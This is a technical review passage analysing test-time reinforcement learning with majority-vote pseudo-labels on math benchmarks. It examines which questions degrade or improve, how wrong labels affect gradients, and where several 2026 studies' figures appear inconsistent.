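*Hi-TTRL* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC 2023. Each step used 8 questions, with 32 rollouts per question for the vote and 16 of those for the update. The researchers sorted the questions by vote share among the 16, where low meant under 25 percent and high meant at least 75 percent. They then used an answer key, which played no part in the training, to count the rollouts that had a positive advantage despite a wrong answer.

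Low vote shares were common early in the run, but high shares gradually replaced them. Questions with low shares had the largest positive advantages, the lowest accuracy and the highest proportion of rollouts that were wrong but got a positive advantage. Questions with high shares had small positive advantages, and almost none of their rollouts were both wrong and given a positive advantage. That proportion could have been very high, because a wrong label with a high share could give a positive advantage to nearly all the rollouts. Below a 25 percent share, at most 3 of the 16 rollouts can match the label, so the proportion can be at most 19 percent. The near-zero proportion at high shares means that almost all the high-share labels on this test were right.

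Xu and colleagues conclude that weak votes strongly amplify incorrect updates. This is correct for a single rollout, because if only one of the 16 matches the label, its advantage is +3.87. It is less clear for the question as a whole, because the total push in that case is about half that of an evenly split vote. Weak votes may still do much of the early damage because they are so common at the start.

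On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, ordinary majority-vote training of the same model also moved questions from low to high vote shares, and the majority-vote reward approached 1. But the gold reward fell almost to zero, so nearly all of the agreement was on wrong answers, whereas on AMC a decisive vote was almost always correct. The paper's table of results nevertheless lists about 17 percent accuracy on Minerva for this method, up from about 8.5 percent before training. The near-zero reward and the 17 percent accuracy could both be right if the table reports a checkpoint from before the fall.

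### The assumption about a question's own label

All the calculations above assume that a question's own label is the main thing that changes the model's answer to it. This holds by construction in Zhang and colleagues' table, where no two questions share a score, and in He and colleagues' four voting runs, which each contain only one problem. But in an ordinary run, the model trains on many questions. With 83 AMC questions and 8 per step, it returns to each question about every ten steps, after training on some 82 others. Those updates change the same parameters, so they can also change its answer to that question. If they raise the correct answer's probability faster than the question's own label lowers it, the majority can flip, and the theorem no longer applies.

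## Which problems and which models get worse

Training on one question can repair or damage a model's answer to another, so only question-by-question records show what a run did to each answer. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) kept such records for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on the test questions themselves, using 64 rollouts for the vote and 32 of those for the update. The runs on MATH-500 and AMC made 30 passes through the questions, and those on AIME made 60.

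### Six outcomes for a question

The study tracks label accuracy, which the main text defines as the fraction of responses to a question that match the true answer. A question's initial accuracy is the average over the first three checkpoints (the points in training at which the program measures the model), and its final accuracy is the average over the last five. The study uses these two numbers to put each question in one of six classes.

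| Class | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points below initial |
| Learned | below 15% | at least 50% |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to just under 70% | more than 15 points below initial |
| Marginal stable | 15% to just under 70% | at most 15 points below initial |
| Always wrong | below 15% | below 50% |

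For the three models combined on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5 percent of questions were answered correctly throughout, 21.6 percent degraded, and 0.7 percent were learned, a ratio of 31 degraded questions to every learned one. Lin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gains come mostly from sharpening on questions the model could already solve.

Results vary widely between runs. The table omits the two marginal classes, and the paper gives no always-wrong share for Qwen3-4B.

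| Model | Questions | Degraded | Learned | Right throughout | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 53.8% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 12.0% | 1.2% | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 63.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AMC | 1.2% | 0.0% | 48.2% | 47.0% |
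| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 74.4% | – |

Most of the headline figure comes from one run, Llama on MATH-500. Of the 1,590 cases (three models on 530 questions each), about 343 degraded, and 269 of those came from that run. Without it, the degraded share would be about 7 percent. The AIME percentages also rest on very few questions. On AIME 2024, Llama degraded on one question and learned one other.

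Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mismatch between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. If a test is far too hard, the model has little accuracy to lose, and if it is easy, the right answer already gets the most votes on nearly every problem. The worst losses should then fall in between, where a model can produce plausible wrong answers that win the vote. They put this range at roughly 30 to 70 percent initial pass@1, which includes Llama on MATH-500.

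Another possible explanation is the length of training. The MATH-500 runs had at least six times as many steps as the others. At 8 questions a step, 30 passes through MATH-500 take about 1,900 steps, while 30 passes through AMC take about 310 and 60 passes through AIME about 225. Llama's results would also be odd if difficulty were the main cause, because it kept 24.1 percent of the AMC questions right throughout but only 2.8 percent of the MATH-500 questions, and MATH-500 is the easier test. A run that got worse on all kinds of questions after many updates would produce this pattern, and these experiments can't rule that out.

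### How the average can rise meanwhile

Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. On each of 60 questions, it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. On each of the other 40, it answers correctly 30 percent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 48 percent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 100 percent on the first 60 questions and falls to zero on the other 40. Average accuracy rises to 60 percent despite the loss on those 40 questions.

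Published AIME scores show signs of this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports accuracy at the end of training over 32 responses to each of the 30 questions. After majority-vote training, four of the five models scored 3.3, 13.3, 16.7 and 20.0 percent on AIME 2024, or exactly one, four, five and six questions. A model would score a whole number of questions if its 32 responses to each question were either all right or all wrong. None of these four models had such a score before training.

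Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has the lowest of the four scores, which rose from 2.9 to 3.3 percent, or from about 28 correct responses out of 960 to about 32. If those 32 were all for one question, as the score suggests, the model ended with no correct responses to the other 29 questions. It would have lost any correct responses it gave to those questions at the start, even though its average rose slightly.

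### Whether the definitions inflate the contrast

The six classes treat gains and losses differently. A fall from 75 to 50 percent counts as degraded, but rises from 50 to 75 percent and from 30 to 100 percent both count as marginal stable. To count as learned, a question must start below 15 percent and gain at least 35 points. In the example with 100 questions, 60 improve by 40 points each, but none counts as learned.

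The class boundaries have other problems. Lin and colleagues call the classes mutually exclusive, but a question that falls from 90 to 65 percent counts as both "stable always right" and "degraded". One that falls from 75 to 58 percent fits no class. Because "initial" accuracy averages the first three checkpoints, very early gains can also count as prior ability. This may affect the results for Qwen3-4B, whose pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 52.9 to 89.1 percent although only 0.4 percent of the questions counted as learned.

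However, these faults explain little of the contrast in the Llama run on MATH-500. The marginal stable class, which could hide large gains, contains only about two questions, since the other five classes add up to 99.6 percent. The always-wrong questions didn't improve on average either. Under a symmetric definition, losses would still far outnumber gains.

A more serious problem is that the class results do not fit the accuracy scores. Llama's degraded questions make up 53.8 percent of the test and lost an average of 63 points of label accuracy, which alone should lower average accuracy by about 34 points. Even if every question had started at the highest accuracy its class allows, the reported changes would leave final accuracy at about 31 percent. But Lin and colleagues list a pass@1 of 52.1 percent after training, up from 43.9. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives at most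 about 72 percent, but the listed score is 81.0.

Sharpening on solved questions can't explain this gap, because the questions that were right throughout the Llama run make up 2.8 percent of the test and can add at most 2.8 points to test accuracy. The listed scores may come from earlier checkpoints than the class results. It is also unclear what label accuracy means, because the appendix describes it as the accuracy of the pseudo-label, not of the responses. That reading would explain why so few questions fall in the middle range, but it would hardly explain the gap, because once a model's responses agree, its single-response accuracy is close to its majority-vote accuracy.

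Other experiments with the same model and test found much smaller losses. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.3 to 57.4 percent on MATH-500 after 40 passes. Of the questions that the model's initial vote got right, training recovered about 90 percent. The paper does not specify whether that run used ordinary majority-vote training or the paper's own variant. In Lin and colleagues' run, 95 percent of the questions classed as either degraded or right throughout were degraded. The two measures differ, and so do the runs (one had about 1,900 steps of 8 questions, the other 600 steps of 32). But the results are too far apart to treat 53.8 percent as a typical loss. The ranking of the three models on MATH-500, with the weakest losing most, is more believable than the size of the losses.

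### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues use the term "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" for the early period in which correct answers still win some votes, before training permanently suppresses them. This window covers about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closes sooner on both AIME tests.

The main evidence comes from questions that ended up degraded or always wrong. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer won the vote on these questions about 58 percent of the time at the start of the run and almost never by the last third. The share of sampled responses that were correct fell from 41.1 percent while the labels were still changing often to 3.3 percent once they settled.

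Part of this decline follows from how the questions were chosen. A question counts as degraded only if the model does well on it at the start of the run and badly at the end, so a curve over such questions has to fall. The timing of the decline is more informative, because a slow decline over the whole run would also have met the definition.

Lin and colleagues describe three phases. First, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one compete for the majority. Then updates suppress the correct answer. Finally, the wrong answer dominates and the label stops changing. The previous section's example of 45 percent against 35 percent is similar, except that the wrong answer led from the start.

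Most degraded questions seem to have started with the correct answer ahead. In the Llama run, degraded questions make up about 60 percent of the group of degraded and always-wrong questions. The correct answer won 58 percent of the early votes in that group, and it would rarely have won on the always-wrong questions, so it must have won nearly every early vote on the degraded ones. But when the correct answer wins the vote on a question, the updates from that question strengthen it, so something else must have weakened it first, such as updates from other questions or general damage to the model. The wrong answer could have won some close votes by luck, but that probably doesn't explain losses on more than half of MATH-500.

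The change must also have come quickly. Degraded questions start with an accuracy of 50 percent or more. Yet across the three models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, a wrong answer already held at least half the votes on about 70 percent of these questions in the early phase.

The claim that the damage is permanent is based on how rarely degraded questions recovered within these runs. Lin and colleagues treat a wrong answer as locked in once it holds more than half the votes. This assumes that only the question's own label affects the model's answer to it. Their modified training method, TTRL-Guard, tries to intervene before a wrong answer gains that majority.

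### Trained questions and unseen ones

He and colleagues tested how training on one question affects others. Sharpening changed whether the greedy answer was right in only three of their 25 single-question runs, described in the previous section. They then picked six MATH-500 questions on which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 passes with 8 rollouts. Although the model learned from mostly wrong responses, its greedy answers to two unseen questions changed from wrong to right.

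As in the 25 runs, the reward was the model's own confidence in its tokens, not a majority vote. The two test questions were also favourable choices, because they were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, and the highest-reward response to each was usually correct. A model in that state needs only a little sharpening, from any source, to start giving the right answer. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer can help on other questions, but two such questions aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

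A second experiment used actual majority votes. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question in the competition-mathematics set DAPO and selected 32 questions on which almost every majority was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these, presumably for 600 steps, as in their other runs of this size. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 labels were right. After step 100, none were, and the model's responses increasingly agreed with the wrong labels. Its accuracy still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, whose questions it had not seen.

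Training can also correct wrong answers to questions in the training set, apparently more often than Lin and colleagues' figure of 0.7 percent. He and colleagues compare two models' majority-vote accuracy before test-time training, over 1,024 responses per question, with the accuracy of single responses afterwards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority vote was right on 50.8 percent of the questions before training, and a single response was right 68.1 percent of the time afterwards. Questions with a correct initial majority could contribute at most 50.8 points to the final score, so at least 17 points must have come from questions whose initial majority was wrong. He and colleagues label the test AIME 2024, but this is probably a mistake, because *TTRL* reports 68.1 percent for this model on AMC.

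The evidence for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is weaker. In He and colleagues' results, the majority vote scored 37.3 percent before training, and single responses scored 48.9 percent afterwards. But Liao and colleagues reported 49.4 percent on AMC for what appears to be the same model, with a vote among only 16 responses. Compared with that figure, training would have brought no gain over the initial vote.

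Both of these models are base models, unlike the three in Lin and colleagues' study. Training can fix a base model's badly formatted or unfinished answers on many questions at once. The learned class also excludes any question whose correct answer starts with 15 percent or more of the responses, even if the initial majority is wrong. A correct answer that starts with 30 percent can lose the vote, then win it during training, and the question still won't count as learned.

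### Questions almost beyond the model

If a model almost never finds the right answer, a majority vote is unlikely to pick it. In the AIME 2025 run mentioned earlier, from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8 percent accuracy, or about 8 correct responses out of 960. The majority answers were mostly wrong, and as their share of the vote approached 100 percent, accuracy fell to zero.

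The paper doesn't name the training method behind this run, but all four methods it compares, including ordinary majority-vote training and the paper's own method, collapsed with this model on this test. All four also collapsed with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where that model had started at 0.3 percent.

Lin and colleagues suggest that voting rarely produces a false consensus when a test is entirely beyond a model. The run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is a counterexample. Such a consensus would barely show up in their classes, because a question can't degrade if its accuracy starts near zero. It counts as always wrong whether the model's errors stay scattered or converge on one answer. Convergence is worse, because once the model gives only that wrong answer, even rewards based on an answer key can't correct it.

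Average accuracy can hardly fall when it starts near zero. *TTRL* reports that two models started at 0.8 percent on AIME 2024. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell to zero and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Oat-Zero rose to 3.3 percent, so their final scores differ by one question. On such tests, the vote share and the accuracy of the labels show more about what training did than the final score does.

### Starting accuracy and model family

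Weaker models sometimes gain more than stronger ones. *TTRL* trained a range of models on MATH-500 for 10 passes, and six of them started with accuracy between 40 and 50 percent.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8% | 51.0% | 10.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Oat-Zero | 41.9% | 55.7% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 52.4% | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 61.6% | 17.7 |
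| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% | 83.4% | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 63.7% | 15.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at least twice as much as any of the other models, so starting accuracy alone can't predict the result. The Qwen model differs from the others in training as well as family, though, because it is a base model and the others have all had further training.

Results for instruction-tuned Qwen models suggest that this explains much of the difference. In *TTRL*, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7 to 73.0 percent on MATH-500. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that majority-vote training raised the instruction-tuned version from 73.2 to 77.9 percent. The two papers' sampling settings differ somewhat, but the base model seems to have gained roughly what ordinary instruction tuning would have given it.

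The Qwen advantage disappears among instruction-tuned models. With the same training settings on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 17.1 points, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 11.6 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 7.4. The two Qwen models started higher and had less room to improve. On AMC, Llama and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained almost the same amount. Llama rose 11.4 points from 18.5 percent, and Qwen rose 11.6 points from 22.0 percent.

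Contamination is another possible reason for large gains in Qwen models. If a model saw the test questions and answers in its original training data, majority voting might help it recall memorized answers. AIME 2025 offers a partial check because the contest took place in February 2025, after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1 to 17.4 percent on AIME 2025, a larger gain than on AIME 2024, where it rose from 12.2 to 20.0 percent. Lin and colleagues also report a larger gain for this model on the 2025 test. Memorized contest answers can't explain the 2025 gains. Each test has only 30 questions, so the comparison is rough, and it doesn't rule out recall on older sets such as MATH-500.

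### Training stage and size

He and colleagues compared 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass through DAPO with a majority-vote reward. Their main measure was reward accuracy, the fraction of rollouts whose majority-vote reward equals their gold reward. This differs from pseudo-label accuracy because a rollout with a wrong answer can correctly receive a reward of 0 even when the label is also wrong.

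The reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, fell to near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 80 percent throughout. The 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40, while another Llama version, fine-tuned on worked responses, improved at first and then collapsed.

In the wider comparison, training stages ranked differently in the two model families. Among the Qwen models, the mathematics-specialized base model and the distilled model held up best, while the ordinary base and instruction-tuned models reached complete agreement by about step 180. Every Llama model eventually collapsed, the base model first and the instruction-tuned model last.

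He et al. attribute the difference to architecture and call the Qwen models fundamentally more stable. But each model family has its own pretraining data, so their comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of data. It also doesn't match the models by starting accuracy. A model that has seen more mathematics may simply have more correct majorities on DAPO. The mathematics-specialized Llama models lasted longer than the ordinary base model, which is some evidence that data matters.

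Smaller models remained stable longer than larger ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model specialized in mathematics lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. Larger models may also learn faster per step and so reach agreement sooner, in which case step counts would exaggerate how much less stable they are.

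This is compatible with Lin et al.'s finding that Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing on MATH-500. Their model had been trained further after the base stage, and most of its initial majority answers were correct. He et al. used a base model on a harder and much larger set of problems.

The largest model in these comparisons is Qwen2.5-32B, a base model tested in *TTRL*. Its score rose from 7.9 to 24.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 55.8 to 83.2 percent on MATH-500. *TTRL* concludes that the method "naturally scales" because larger models produce more accurate votes. But Qwen2.5-7B reached 23.3 and 80.5 percent on the same tests, so the 32B model finished less than three points ahead on each, despite having more than four times as many parameters. *TTRL* gives only average scores for the 32B model, which could hide losses on individual questions. The largest model with results for each of the six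 outcome classes has 7 billion parameters.

### Multiple-choice tests

On multiple-choice questions, wrong votes are split among fewer answers. Majority-vote training helps little on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. *TTRL* reports changes ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9 across six models. Several models started close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their majority answers carried little information about the right answer.

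The losses are far larger on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options. The table shows final accuracy under ordinary majority-vote training in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, alongside the same models' results on MATH-500.

| Model | MMLU-Pro mathematics | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% → 10.9% | 50.7% → 62.3% |
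| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% → collapsed | 40.3% → 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% → 46.0% | 63.5% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% → 65.9% | 73.2% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% → 76.1% | 74.0% → 79.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, the three models with the lowest starting accuracy got worse and the other two improved. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended near the level of random guessing. But starting accuracy can't fully explain the results. Llama started slightly lower on MATH-500 than on MMLU-Pro, yet it gained 17 points on MATH-500 and collapsed on MMLU-Pro. Two Qwen models started within two points of each other on MMLU-Pro, but the one specialized in mathematics gained 10.7 points while the other lost 7.6.

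The weaker models may have failed on MMLU-Pro because of its answer format, or because training continued more than five times as long. The subject is unlikely to be the cause, since both tests consist of mathematics questions. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so many different mistakes can end in the same letter. Its runs also made 80 passes through 1,351 questions, while the runs on the other test made 40 passes through 500. At 32 questions a step, that is about 3,400 steps compared with about 600.

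## Why wrong labels can still produce good updates

Many of the runs described so far raised average accuracy even though most of their starting labels were wrong. This is partly because a wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong.

### Lucky hits

In *TTRL*, a "lucky hit" is a wrong rollout that correctly gets 0 because its answer differs from a pseudo-label that is also wrong. Suppose the model produces ten rollouts on the question about the divisors of 360. Three end in 22, two end in the correct answer, 24, and the other five each end in a different wrong answer.

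| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Gold reward | Majority-vote advantage | Gold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.50 |
| 24 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +2.00 |
| Five others | 1 each | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.50 |

The five scattered errors correctly get a reward of 0, so half of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. But the two correct rollouts also get 0, and the update penalizes them as much as the scattered errors. In general, if a wrong label has vote share $v$ and a fraction $c$ of the rollouts are correct, the fraction of correct rewards is $1 - v - c$.

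This fraction is large when the model is weak and its errors are spread across many different answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the initial labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Rewards based on a correct label are all correct, so about 87 percent of the rewards on the mislabelled questions must have been correct. *TTRL* notes that the base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of its predictions, so most wrong rollouts disagreed with the label.

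Reward accuracy can overstate how useful the rewards are, though. If none of the rollouts is correct, a program that gives every rollout 0 has perfect reward accuracy, but the model learns nothing from those rewards. When some rollouts are correct, a wrong label rewards none of the rollouts that the gold reward does, so the two rewards are negatively correlated (−0.33 in the table).

Lucky hits also become rarer as more rollouts agree on a wrong answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) points out that the argument fails when one systematic mistake becomes the most common answer, because the vote then rewards many wrong rollouts and penalizes the correct ones. If 90 percent of the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, at most 10 percent of the rewards can be right. Lucky hits therefore limit the damage from a wrong label, but they can't explain why a model would improve on a question whose label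 is wrong, so that improvement has to come from other questions.

### One question among many

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of a label depends on the whole batch. Each question contributes a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make its favoured rollouts more probable and the others less so. The program adds up these gradients and makes one update to the parameters, which all the questions share.

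They first measured how much a small step along one question's gradient changes the model's output on that question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the change was only 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the change from a step along another question's gradient. (If each question had its own parameters, the other question's gradient would have no effect.) In a large batch, the many other gradients therefore outweigh the question's own. The table gives the share of the change in a question's output that comes from its own gradient.

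| Model | 8 questions | 16 questions | 64 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4% | 0.86% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 25.7% | 0.83% | – |

With 64 or more questions in the batch, the share is below 1 percent for all three models. This understates the effect, because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. A step ten times as long produced about a hundred times the change. The square root of the share shows that a question's own gradient moves its output about 3 to 9 percent as far as the whole batch does. That is still small, but on Llama with 8 questions the figure is over half.

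Wilson and colleagues then looked at 76 questions with wrong majorities in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82 percent of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from other questions, which contributed 0.075 to the average cosine between the batch update and each question's gold gradient, while the question's own mislabelled gradient contributed 0.007. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.) With gold rewards, the other questions contributed almost the same amount, 0.074.

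The question's own contribution is slightly positive even though a wrong label penalizes correct rollouts. One likely reason is that rollouts ending in the wrong majority answer share many steps with the correct ones. Another is that about a third of the rollouts in the first step had no readable final answer, and training on any label teaches the model to give an answer.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

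If each question's answers depend mostly on the rest of the batch, what matters is whether the errors from many wrong labels add up or cancel. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

$$G_{\mathrm{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}} + E_{\perp}.$$

$\beta$ is the shrinkage. If it is 0.1 and there is no perpendicular part, the update points in the right direction but is 10 percent too short, much as if the learning rate were lower. The perpendicular part is the misdirection, and its size relative to the gold update is $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\mathrm{gold}}\|$. With no shrinkage, $R_\perp = 0.22$ turns the update about 12 degrees away from gold.

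How misdirection depends on batch size follows from the way vectors add. The squared length of a sum of $B$ vectors consists of their $B$ squared lengths plus a term for each of the $B(B-1)$ ordered pairs. If the vectors have typical length $s$ and an average alignment of $\rho$ between pairs, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big).$$

The sum grows with the square root of $B$ when $\rho = 0$, as in a random walk, but eventually grows in proportion to $B$ when $\rho$ is positive. Wilson and colleagues call this alignment coherence.

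Now suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong labels. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and coherence of the perpendicular errors from those questions, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the same quantities for the gold gradients of the whole batch. Applying the formula to the $\varepsilon B$ errors and the $B$ gold gradients, and dividing one by the other, gives their Proposition 2:

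$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

If the errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$), the misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do share a direction, the misdirection can't fall below $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ in a large batch.

The table applies the formula to a batch with 30 percent wrong labels, errors as long as the gold gradients, and a gold coherence of 0.02.

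| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors share no direction | Misdirection if errors are as coherent as gold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

With 256 questions, for example, the denominator is $1 + 255 \times 0.02 = 6.1$. If the errors share no direction, $R_\perp^2$ is 0.3/6.1, or about 0.049, and its square root is 0.22. With 8 questions, the coherence of the errors makes little difference, because the batch is too small for the errors to cancel or the gold gradients to build up.

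### What the gradients look like

A gold coherence of 0.02 is realistic. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, Wilson and colleagues measured 0.022 for questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 for those where it was wrong. The errors caused by majority voting had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards.

The researchers also compared whole updates on five models. Even two gold updates from different questions differ, so the comparison needs a baseline. They split the questions into halves and measured how well the gold updates from the two halves matched. They then replaced one of these gold updates with a majority-vote update.

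| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Estimated cosine for a very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column removes the noise from having a limited number of questions. It divides the cosine between majority-vote and gold updates by the geometric mean of two other cosines, one between two gold updates and one between two majority-vote updates. Sampling error can push this estimate above 1. For all five models, the result is consistent with the two rewards producing updates in exactly the same direction on average, though the 95 percent intervals for the Llama models have lower ends of 0.92 and 0.94.

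To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the gold rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. They chose which rewards to flip at random in one version, and in the other they flipped those of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the large-batch cosine between each resulting update and the gold update.

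| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A short calculation explains the random result. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. The added $\varepsilon$ is the same for every rollout, so it disappears when the program subtracts the group average. Flipping 30 percent of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 40 percent of its size without changing its direction. The length rule, however, favours short responses on every question. At 30 percent, the resulting update points slightly away from gold.

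A wrong pseudo-label changes the rewards of every rollout that gives the majority answer or the correct one, so the reward errors within a question aren't independent. Errors cancel across questions only if different questions go wrong for different reasons. A model that doesn't count a number as its own divisor will make the same mistake on every question about counting divisors. A varied batch contains few such questions, but in a batch made up entirely of them, the errors would probably point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to fail where misconceptions are widely shared.

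### Twenty steps of training

The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on a set of 29,000 mathematics problems, once with gold rewards and once with majority-vote rewards. Both runs used the same questions in the same order, with 256 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The analysis covers the first 20 steps, or 5,120 questions, which is less than a fifth of the set.

Before training, the models' majority answer among 64 responses was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority, while 3 of the other 68 had gone from right to wrong. Some majorities change by chance when the models answer again, but that would have corrected only about 7 percent of the wrong ones, compared with the observed 20 percent. Since the models weren't training on these problems, they must have improved through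 updates from other questions.

Gold rewards still worked better. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised single-response accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for gold training. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 responses by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for gold training. Majority-vote training thus achieved 90 percent of gold training's gain in single-response accuracy, but only about a quarter of its gain in vote accuracy. Much of the benefit of majority-vote training therefore came from sharpening, which makes the model give its most common answers more often.

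At step 10, both gold runs beat both majority-vote runs on the hardest problems, by an average of 4.9 points in the 64-response vote. Runs with the same reward differed by at most 1 point, so the gap seems larger than the variation between runs, although Wilson and colleagues describe it as smaller. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so ordinary misdirection within a step probably isn't its cause.

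One possible cause is that small errors accumulate from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than a random walk. If this alignment persisted, vector addition implies that the accumulated error would start growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps after about 33 steps (1/0.030). Nine steps are too few to tell whether it persists, and most runs in earlier sections lasted hundreds of steps.

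Wrong majorities also grew stronger during this short run. The gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15 with majority-vote training but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with gold labels. Misdirection nevertheless fell from 0.43 at the start to 0.24 at step 20, after rising to 0.62 at step 10. The researchers have no explanation for the rise at step 10, when even the gold updates agreed poorly with one another.

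### The questions left out

These comparisons omit questions on which all 16 rollouts get the same gold reward. If all 16 are correct, the omission is harmless because both rewards give zero advantage. But if none are correct, the gold update is zero while majority voting can still reinforce a wrong answer.

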